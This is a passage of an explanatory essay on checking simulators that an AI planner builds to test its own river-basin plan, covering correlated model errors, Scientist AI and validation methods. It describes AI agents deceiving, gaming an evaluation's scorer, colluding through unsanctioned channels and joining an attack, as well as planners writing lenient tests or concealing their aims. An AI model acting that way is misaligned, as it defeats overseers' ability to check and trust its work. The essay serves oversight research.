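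Some evidence about how AI agents behave makes this plausible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to. METR was not aware of any agent taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It also investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and concluded in August 2026 that the agents had been trying to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. These findings do not concern planners that write simulators, but they give officials more reason to worry about a planner that tries to pass the test than about one with a secret plan for the river.

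Which precautions are useful depends on whether the planner shaped the simulator deliberately. Honest errors are more likely where less is known, so hydrologists can concentrate on the poorly studied parts of the basin, but a deliberate omission could be anywhere, including in a part the planner understands well. The planner's good record is also weaker evidence, because it could build accurate simulators for plans people can check and a lenient one for a plan they can't. Asking the planner what it left out would help if it was careless, but if it left something out on purpose, its answer is little use and somebody else has to control the test.

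### The case for using the planner

The planner may nevertheless know more about the basin than anyone else. It may have read every published study of the river, and it can build a simulator from what it has read faster than a team of hydrologists could. If officials exclude it from the work, the test may be more independent but leave out mechanisms the planner would have included.

A failure in the planner's own simulator is also informative. If a plan fails even under the assumptions of the system that wrote it, the planner has probably overlooked how the plan's rules interact, and officials can send it back without paying for any other test. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it shows mainly that the plan is consistent with the planner's own assumptions. The simulator is therefore useful for rejecting bad plans early, as long as nobody treats a pass as grounds for approval.

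The planner can also list the assumptions its plan depends on. For the cut in deliveries, the list should include the assumption that all the water the farmers don't receive stays in the river. A hydrologist who reads this is likely to ask about wells, even if the planner has never considered them.

Once the hydrologist has added pumping, the planner can work out how wrong each assumption may be before the plan fails. To save 80 units in ten years, the plan needs

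100 × (1 − r × d) ≥ 80

so r × d can be at most 0.2. If half of the pumped water comes from the river, the plan works only as long as the farmers replace no more than 4 of every 10 units they lose. Officials no longer need an exact forecast of the farmers' behaviour. They need to judge whether the farmers will pump more than that, and anyone who knows the valley could probably tell them.

A plan with thousands of rules may depend on hundreds of assumptions, too many for people to examine each one closely. Officials could ask the planner to rank these assumptions, starting with those that would make the plan fail if they were only slightly wrong. But the ranking would come from the planner's own simulator, so it could be badly wrong about any assumption that matters because of a mechanism the simulator lacks.

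### A world model recovered from the planner's choices

Officials may be able to learn how the planner models the world from its choices, instead of relying on what it writes down. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently general agent's choices contain a world model, which other people can recover by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does, without access to its internal workings.

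The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state the world is in. It also assumes that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, and that the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. For each goal that consists of up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ now stands for the agent's failure rate.

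The method offers the agent two goals that it cannot pursue together, and its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose someone wants to know how often opening a certain gate floods a meadow. The agent can try to produce either a series of openings with at most 30 floods in 100 or a series with more than 30. If it chooses the first, flooding probably follows less than about 30 percent of the time. The questioner then changes the threshold until the agent's choice switches, and the threshold at that point is an estimate of P.

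Richens and colleagues show that the error in such an estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1, the method estimates a true probability of 0.20 to within about 0.06. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The method recovers nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better using only that agent's choices.

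Rare events are a weak point. If the true probability is 0.01, the error for the same agent can be as large as 0.015, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can be very competent by this standard without having learned about something that happens one time in a hundred.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent sees only partly and to less general agents.

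A river basin with four reservoirs, each at one of ten levels, has 10,000 states, and 100 million pairs of states for every action. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. They hope people could use recovered models to make agents safer, particularly where an agent knows more than its supervisors. The theorem suggests, for example, that a capable agent could supply the world model that guaranteed-safe AI needs.

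However, the theorem guarantees an accurate model only where the agent is competent. A planner that does not account for the wells will do badly at goals that depend on groundwater, so the guarantee does not cover those goals. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that assumes only that the agent acts sensibly according to its own model of the world, and this variant recovers that model, including its mistakes. For the planner in the groundwater example, the recovered model would show 10 units saved each year, the same as the simulator, so officials who tested the plan in it would be checking the plan against the assumptions that produced it.

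The method assumes that the agent pursues the goals people give it. If a planner has aims of its own and holds back when questioned, the recovered model may contain errors that the formula does not limit.

The recovered model is more useful for comparison. Suppose it shows 6 units saved a year while the simulator the planner wrote shows 10. The planner is then acting as if farmers pump groundwater but has left pumping out of the test, carelessly or deliberately, and officials have good reason to reject the simulator. If the recovered model and the simulator both show 10 while a hydrologist's model shows 6, officials know to send someone to count the wells. If all three show 10, the comparison gives them no reason to count the wells.

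## When a different AI builds the simulator

Officials can have an AI system that took no part in the planning build the simulator. It could work as fast as the planner, and it might account for the farmers' wells when the planner does not. How much protection this gives depends on how often the two systems miss the same things. Researchers have found that language models share many of the same mistakes when answering questions, even when the models come from rival companies.

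### Five ways to separate the builder from the planner

The builder can differ from the planner in its developer, its training data, its architecture (the design of its neural network) and its objective (what its training rewards). Officials can also withhold the planner's reasoning from the builder.

| Difference | Error it makes less likely | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | One company's training methods give both systems the same quirk or hidden aim | Both companies train on the same public text, or one builds on the other's model |
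| Training data | Both systems learn the same false claim or lack the same document | No document anywhere mentions the farmers' private pumps |
| Architecture | Both networks fail in a way peculiar to one design | Two designs learn the same mistake from the same data |
| Objective | Training rewards the builder when plans pass, so it writes lenient simulators | An honest builder has never learned about the wells |
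| No sight of the planner's reasoning | The builder copies the assumption that all the saved water stays in the river | The builder makes that assumption unprompted |

For the wells, the most useful difference between the planner and the builder is probably their data, which officials can vary without training a new model. They could give the builder well permits, pumping records and interviews with farmers that the planner never received. Giving the planner these documents too would improve the plan, but a mistake in them could then affect both the plan and the test.

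Hiding the planner's reasoning is tricky because the builder needs to know which actions to simulate. Officials could give the builder a list of twenty possible measures, only some of which the plan uses, and withhold the plan's rules and the arguments for them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar precaution useful when language models tested code.

A planner that tries plan after plan can get around all five differences. If the simulator has a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing each bad plan, independently of the others, a planner that submits 100 bad plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of submissions would help more here than changing the builder.

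### Shared mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their test results.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
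| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |

Choosing a model from another developer or with another architecture reduces shared errors only slightly. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. When two models of average accuracy that shared neither were both wrong, they still gave the same answer about 40 percent of the time, three times the chance rate.

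Accuracy made more difference than a shared developer. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added 2 points. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with accurate models.

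Models from different companies may share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

High accuracy also makes overlap harder to measure, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

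similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent of the questions. Both would be wrong on 1 percent and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so they would agree on about 81.3 percent by chance. If they agree on 88 percent, their similarity is about 0.36. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

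Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Controlling for the judged models' accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still statistically significant. One large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent.

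In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared only similarly accurate models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that an unusual architecture might not be enough to avoid it. The trend is a correlation. Nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

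Later studies find the same pattern in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

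*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what a simulator builder does, because its 15 models had to estimate quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. A single model's random errors were unrelated from run to run, so averaging could remove them. Averaging could not remove the error that recurred in every run, and other models largely shared that error.

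### From questions to simulators

All these studies use sets of questions, but a simulator is a program. The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986). They collected 27 versions of one program, which people at two universities had written separately from the same specification, and ran a million tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

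AI systems that write simulators from one description of a river basin would be in a similar position to these programmers, and would also have training data in common. Everyone in the experiment worked from the same specification, so the experiment was not designed to show what happens when the specification leaves something out.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems from different developers omit the same mechanism from a simulator. The overlap could be smaller than the overlap in their errors on multiple-choice questions, since a builder can test its code against data and correct some mistakes. It could also be larger, because a multiple-choice question lists the right answer, while a builder has to think of the mechanism unprompted. The six loan programs that gave the same wrong answer in the work of Abdul-Muumin and colleagues are a reason for concern, but they were all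 written by one company's models.

Officials could directly measure how often the planner and the simulator's builder miss the same mechanism. They would choose thirty basins that hydrologists understand well, leave one known mechanism out of each description, and ask several AI systems to build simulators. They would then calculate how often the builder omits the mechanism in the basins where the planner missed it too.

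### How many models a group is worth

Several AI systems could each build a simulator, and officials could average the results. To see how much this helps, suppose that n simulators estimate how much water a plan will save. Their errors average zero over many basins, each has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. As with the simulated farmers, the variance of the average error is then

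ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

With k unrelated simulators, the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated simulators that would do as well as the group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent models. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so however many such models are used, they count as no more than 2. Three models with the 0.77 correlation from the forecasting study count as about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1.

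*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows why the limit exists by splitting each model's error into a shared part and a private part:

error of model j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

The models all share the term U, and each also has its own term ξ. Averaging across models shrinks the ξ terms but does not reduce U.

The formula can understate a group's value when some simulators are more closely correlated than others. Suppose four of five simulators are copies and the fifth is unrelated to them. The average correlation is 0.6, and a plain average of the five is worth about 1.5 independent simulators. If officials instead give the four copies half the weight and the fifth simulator the other half, the group is worth 2. Adding one unusual builder can therefore help more than adding several of the usual kind, if its simulator is about as accurate.

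It can also be much too optimistic. A correlation does not capture any constant error that all the models share. If every simulator overstates the saving by 4 units a year in every basin, averaging leaves all 4 units in place, whatever the value of ρ. The study of 15 small models found something similar in one comparison, where pooling the models did not reduce their bias at all, although unrelated biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of their size. Overlap may also be concentrated in the few basins where an obscure mechanism matters, and an average correlation would not show this.

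*The Universe of Universes* (2026) applies the formula to models that vote, but the formula was derived for averages of numbers, which behave differently from votes. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Kim and colleagues' figures for identical wrong answers are not the kind of correlation the formula uses, so 0.60 is not a valid value for ρ.

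### A builder that only predicts

Changing the objective of the AI that builds a simulator could protect officials against one made lenient on purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen without pursuing goals of its own.

The design starts from Bayesian reasoning. The system considers many theories of how the world works, gives each a starting probability called the prior, and updates it as data arrive:

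probability of theory given data ∝ prior probability × probability of data under the theory

The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Each theory of the river basin is in effect a separate simulator, weighted by its posterior probability. Suppose the system has three theories about the farmers' wells.

| Effect of pumping | Posterior probability | Chance that the plan leaves a city short |
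|---|---|---|
| Takes no water from the river | 70% | 1% |
| Takes some water from the river | 25% | 20% |
| Takes nearly all its water from the river | 5% | 70% |

Weighting the theories by their probabilities gives a 9.2 percent chance of harm. That estimate is too low if the second or third theory is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the highest chance of harm under any theory that is still plausible.

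They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. With α = 0.1, the first two theories stay and the bound on harm is 20 percent. With α = 0.04, the third also stays and the bound rises to 70 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, provided that

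α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

This caution is useful for the wells because the past river flows come from years when the farmers hardly pumped, so they can't show which of the three theories is right. The cautious bound keeps any worrying theory that is plausible enough, whereas averaging would dilute it.

The guarantee depends above all on the true theory being among the candidates. If every theory omits the wells, the true theory has a prior of zero and no positive α satisfies the condition, but the calculation would still produce a reassuring number. Even if the true theory is included, its prior may be tiny. With a prior of one in a million and δ = 0.05, α must be below 1 in 20 million. Nearly every far-fetched theory could then stay on the list, and officials would have to reject nearly every plan.

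Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game. An agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, and a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very low α, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the safeguard blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, the safeguard did about as well as the ordinary weighted average. The 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one, which would not be the case for a real river basin.

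They list several open problems, including how to calculate the posterior for realistic theories, how to correct for a neural network's errors in estimating it, and how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. A planner that searches for a plan with a low estimated risk would pose the last of these problems.

### What LawZero has shown

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers might train such a system. The developers would mark most training text as claims that somebody made. If fifty reports contain the claim that all the saved water stays in the river, the system would learn that fifty reports contain it, and would estimate separately whether it is true. Training would reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after people use its predictions.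 Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

A builder with this training would get no reward for a simulator that lets plans pass. But a dangerous system might still arise by accident, so Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of that:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training does not encourage. It doesn't measure either number, and R looks especially hard to measure because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.

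The argument covers hidden goals in a single system. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, and it does not settle whether the data contain enough information to reveal a hazard. So it could give officials some reason to trust that a builder did not leave out the wells on purpose, but no reason to think the builder knew about them.

By late 2026 the case for Scientist AI was still mainly theoretical. The paper sets out requirements for marking the training text but gives no finished algorithm, and the experiments to test its assumptions are proposals, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). An experiment on LawZero's research page tested whether existing language models could detect disturbances to their internal activity, but it did not test Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power for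 training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the team's immediate goal is to build a safeguard for existing models, and that one member hopes to integrate the method into other companies' systems. A Scientist AI made from an existing model would have a different objective from the planner but could inherit many of the same gaps in knowledge.

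### Collusion between planner and builder

A builder with its own goals might deliberately help the planner. Drexler argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that capable AI systems will not automatically collude, and that people can make collusion difficult by using varied systems with separate histories and restricting how they communicate.

In the river basin, a builder trying to help the planner has to know which flaw to hide. If it finishes the simulator before the planner starts work, it can only be lenient in general, for example by overstating how much water flows into the reservoirs. Officials could detect that by running plans they already know are bad. They could also have two builders compete, and reward each for reporting flaws that experts confirm. A builder that did not report the wells would then risk losing to one that did. Officials should also penalize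 false alarms, or the builders will learn to reject every plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate without exchanging messages, by reasoning about one another's code, and in effect act as a single agent. This seems more plausible for two copies of one model than for systems from different developers, because each must predict the other accurately. But Goel and colleagues found that capable models are becoming more alike in the mistakes they make. If they are also becoming more alike in other ways, using a different developer's model may offer less protection in future.

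Officials may also fail to keep the systems apart. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to 2026 incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents came from one company and were in the same evaluation, so they had more in common than a planner and builder from rival firms would. The incident still shows that an instruction to isolate agents is not enough, and that somebody has to check for unexpected channels between them.

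A builder without goals would have no motive to collude, but the safety argument for Scientist AI leaves interactions between several such systems to future work. Training the AIs separately and restricting communication between them reduces unintentional errors they share as well as the risk of collusion, so officials can justify these measures without first deciding how likely collusion is.

### Learning from disagreement

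Suppose the cut in farm deliveries saves 10 units of water a year in one simulator and 6 in another. Officials can compare the results month by month to find where they first differ, then look for the equation responsible. In this case, it would be the one linking wells to the river. A hydrologist can investigate that link without reading the rest of either program. Officials can also search for futures in which the simulators disagree about whether the plan passes, and leave differences that never change the verdict for later.

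Averaging the two results would give 8 units and hide the reason for the difference. A majority vote can also hide correct answers. In the Colombian law study, 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had the correct answer. A person still has to work out which model that is, and with 15 models, there will often be one that disagrees with the majority and is wrong.

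To see how much officials learn from each result, suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them flawed, and officials test every plan in two simulators. Each simulator misses 60 of the flawed plans, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

| | Flawed plans | Sound plans |
|---|---|---|
| Both simulators pass the plan | 48 | 855 |
| The simulators disagree | 24 | 45 |
| Both reject the plan | 28 | 0 |

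Experts who examine the 69 disputed plans will find flaws in about a third of them, compared with a tenth of all plans. Agreement between the simulators helps much less. If officials approve every plan that one simulator passes, about one in 16 approved plans is flawed. Requiring both simulators to pass a plan lowers that to about one in 19. It would be one in 25 if the simulators' misses were unrelated.

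A large group of models can agree on a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Such near-unanimous errors were rare, but each of those questions had nine wrong answers. Simulators that all leave out the wells may likewise agree closely on how much water is saved.

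When simulators agree, officials can ask each builder separately which mechanisms it considered. The agreement is some evidence about the wells if both builders examined the well records and calculated that pumping has little effect, but it is no evidence if neither considered pumping.

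## How a simulator can be validated for plans nobody has tried

Comparing simulators cannot reveal a mechanism that every builder left out, so officials also need real-world evidence. The most relevant evidence would be the results of the new plan, but nobody has carried it out. Officials can still compare the simulator's predictions with past events, next season's outcomes, or the results of a trial in a few districts. They can also test it on other plans whose faults they already know. In each case, someone has to judge how far the result applies to the new plan.

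### The dispute over validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They were concerned about models that governments used to justify public decisions, such as the plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

Proof is possible in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where people have fixed the meaning of every symbol. A groundwater model is open because it depends on how easily water moves through the rock at every point, and people have measured this at only a few places. They could drill more holes, but closely spaced holes might change how the water flows, and knowing the rock perfectly would require digging up the whole region.

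A good match with observations doesn't prove that a simulator is correct, because a wrong model might also reproduce last year's reservoir levels. A mismatch does show that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the model's main idea, an input or a measurement.

Oreskes and her co-authors accept that successful predictions can support a model by degrees, especially if numerous and varied. They object to the words "verified" and "validated" because these suggest proof. The US Department of Energy, for instance, had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Checking that a simulator matches the world well enough for one decision is a more modest aim, but it still requires someone to define "well enough".

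Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true. She points out that modellers usually know from the start that parts of their model are false, because they simplified them on purpose, so testing its truth makes little sense. It can even be harmful, since people who think a good match with data has confirmed the whole model may trust results that its simplifications cannot support.

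She separates success on one occasion from reliability. A model is adequate on one occasion if using it achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way in those circumstances are very likely to achieve the purpose. Reliability therefore depends on the users, their methods and the circumstances as well as on the equations. A model with excellent equations can still be inadequate because its users don't understand it or because it magnifies errors in the data they feed it.

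Climate scientists already do roughly this. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some recent climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

Parker agrees with the older argument that past success does not guarantee future success, so her proposal does not refute that argument. She replaces a claim that no evidence could establish with one that evidence can support. Critics reply that people often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for the purpose they care about. Parker concedes this and suggests asking in those cases whether the model is adequate for an easier purpose, such as showing what could happen instead of what will.

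### Adequacy for rejecting and accepting a plan

A simulator can be good enough to reject plans but not to accept them. Rejecting a plan is often easier because one credible simulated failure is enough, even if many of the simulator's other results are poor. Accepting a plan requires a simulator that is very likely to expose a serious flaw if the plan has one.

How accurate a simulator must be depends on how far the plan's real result would be from the result needed. The simulator without wells shows the cut in farm deliveries saving 100 units instead of 60. That error leads to the wrong verdict on the plan if the cities need 80 units, but not if they need only 50. In Parker's terms, the simulator would be adequate in the second case, but not for judging such plans in general.

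The way people choose plans also matters. Suppose a simulator has been right about fifty plans that engineers wrote. A planner then searches ten thousand plans and submits the one with the best simulated result. Such a search favours plans that the simulator overrates, so the fifty successes are weak evidence about this new type of use.

Parker describes how Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a model for comparing water policies in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta through the end of the century. Nobody could test its long-term projections directly, so the modellers checked whether, for past years, it correctly placed the water in a key set of lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. This was sensible because policies succeed or fail at those levels. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting reductions in flood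 damage were plausible.

Experts can usefully check how a model responds to a new policy, but they cannot reveal a problem that they have also overlooked. Parker also notes that the modellers do not explain why their favourable answers are together enough. An official could ask for that explanation in advance by having the validator state which results would make the simulator unfit for the decision.

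### Tests against history

The easiest test is to start the simulator in a past year, give it the inflows and releases that occurred, and compare its reservoir levels with the measured ones. This catches many ordinary mistakes. For example, if a simulator subtracts evaporation twice, its levels will soon be far too low.

A pass is less informative because simulators with different structures can fit the same record. Suppose a reservoir loses 20 units of water a year to evaporation and 10 to seepage through its bed, but the simulator has 30 units of evaporation and no seepage. The two errors cancel, so the simulator reproduces every past year. Now a plan moves the water to a deeper reservoir with half the surface area and the same seepage. The real loss falls from 30 units to 20, but the simulated loss falls to 15. The errors no longer cancel because the plan reduces evaporation but not seepage.

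Modellers often try to make the test harder by splitting the record, adjusting the simulator to fit the first half and testing it on the second. But Oreskes and her co-authors observe that the simulator usually fits the second half poorly, and the modellers adjust it again. The second half then becomes part of the calibration, and nobody has tested the final version on new data.

They also cite a review of five studies in which researchers went back to hydrological models years later and compared the predictions with what had happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Sometimes the modellers had misunderstood the system, and sometimes conditions changed in ways they had not foreseen. Several had calibrated their models on records too short to include the full range of natural conditions. Five old studies cannot establish how often modern simulators fail, but they show that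 a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly.

When an AI builds the simulator, it may already have read about the outcomes during training. Splitting the record does not help if reports on both halves were in its training text. An AI that has read how low a reservoir fell in a famous drought may, without intending to cheat, choose a seepage rate that reproduces the low point even though it hasn't found the real cause. Hydrologists remember famous droughts too, but they have probably read fewer published records.

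Officials can reduce the leak by testing on unpublished records, such as an irrigation district's paper logs, or on years after the builder's training data ended. They can also remove names and dates from published records, though a distinctive drought might still be recognisable. These steps do not solve the problem of short records.

### Forecasts registered in advance

The outcome can't leak into a simulator if nobody knows it yet. Before the season begins, the builder gives an outside party a frozen copy of the simulator and its forecasts. Someone other than the builder scores the forecasts when the measurements arrive. Google's forecasting software passed a test of this kind in the live 2025/26 competition, so that result is stronger evidence than its earlier one.

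A scorer should check the stated uncertainty as well as the error. If the simulator gives 90 percent ranges for 40 river gauges, about 36 of the measurements should fall inside them. If only 28 do, the ranges may be too narrow. But the 40 gauges share the same weather, so one unexpectedly dry summer could spoil many forecasts together. Suppose that success at any two gauges has a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective size of a group, the 40 forecasts then count as

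40 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent ones. Officials would learn more from several different seasons than from more gauges in one season.

The people checking a simulator cannot wait thirty years to see whether a thirty-year plan works, but they can ask for forecasts of the intermediate quantities the plan depends on, such as groundwater levels, the area farmers plant and the amount they pump. A simulator that gets the reservoir level right but the pumping badly wrong probably contains errors that cancel. If the builder changes the simulator after a bad season, the new version has to start a new track record of forecasts.

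Advance forecasts still test the simulator mainly under the policies in force, but officials can sometimes test it on a change that will happen anyway. If a canal will close for repairs next spring, the builder can forecast how much the farmers on that canal will pump.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong structure

A system can predict very well without representing the world correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and treats every column as open will name a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Testers can detect the flaw only in positions where at least one column is full.

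In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. One transformer, trained on the shortest routes, found the shortest route on 97 percent of new trips. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with a random legal one.

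| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The two models look equally reliable when there are no detours. The wandering model was trained on many routes through the city, including ones that no sensible driver would choose, and it handled detours much better. For a river simulator, the equivalent would be records from many different operating policies, which a well-run basin may not have.

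Vafa and colleagues also tested whether each model recognized that two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should have the same legal continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the wandering model 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the wandering model's routes included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that neither model had recovered the street map.

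Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later disputed part of this in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the wandering model's internal activity and found a largely faithful map. For 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested, they could use this activity to detect the taxi's presence at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent of intersections for the shortest-route model.

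The wandering model had difficulty keeping track of its position on the map. It often failed deep into a trip when the destination was still far away. This situation made up 0.1 percent of its ordinary cases but 5.4 percent of those in a stress test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the share of test trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

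The evidence for a wrong map is therefore strong for the shortest-route model and much weaker for the wandering one. An official who sees only the routes can't tell whether the map is wrong or the model is using a good map badly. Either fault could make a simulator unfit for a new plan, but they need different fixes. Training the model on more long trips might fix the second.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and three co-authors, 2025) examines the same problem using planets. It introduces a test called an inductive bias probe. The researchers repeatedly fit a trained model to small artificial data sets that are consistent with a known theory, such as Newton's mechanics, and then examine how the model extends the pattern to new cases. If the model has learned the theory, its predictions for those cases should tend to obey it.

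*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that predicted orbits very accurately, but whose internal representations did not contain the force of gravity, even after training on 20 billion tokens, the units of data a transformer reads. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to the model's design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours, so it never learned a good map of space.

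Researchers gave a transformer ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to its training data so that it would tolerate its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it began to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. These fixes were fairly simple, but the researchers knew which law they were looking for. Someone modelling farmers and wells has no equally reliable law to compare the model with.

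A model that only continues ellipses and a model based on gravity can both predict where an undisturbed planet will be next month. The first can't predict what would happen if the sun were heavier, because it doesn't include the sun's mass. Testing a plan likewise requires predicting the effect of a change.

Extreme conditions can expose a similar weakness. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above from an AI weather model's training data, then tested the model on Category 5 storms. It forecast global weather about as accurately as a version trained on all the data, but it could not accurately forecast the strongest storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because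 it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Records of severe droughts in other places might therefore help a simulator of a river basin. A good average score would not show whether the simulator fails in a drought worse than any in the data used to build it.

### Trials that change something

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's work to explain that predicting what will probably happen is not enough, because it differs from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions.

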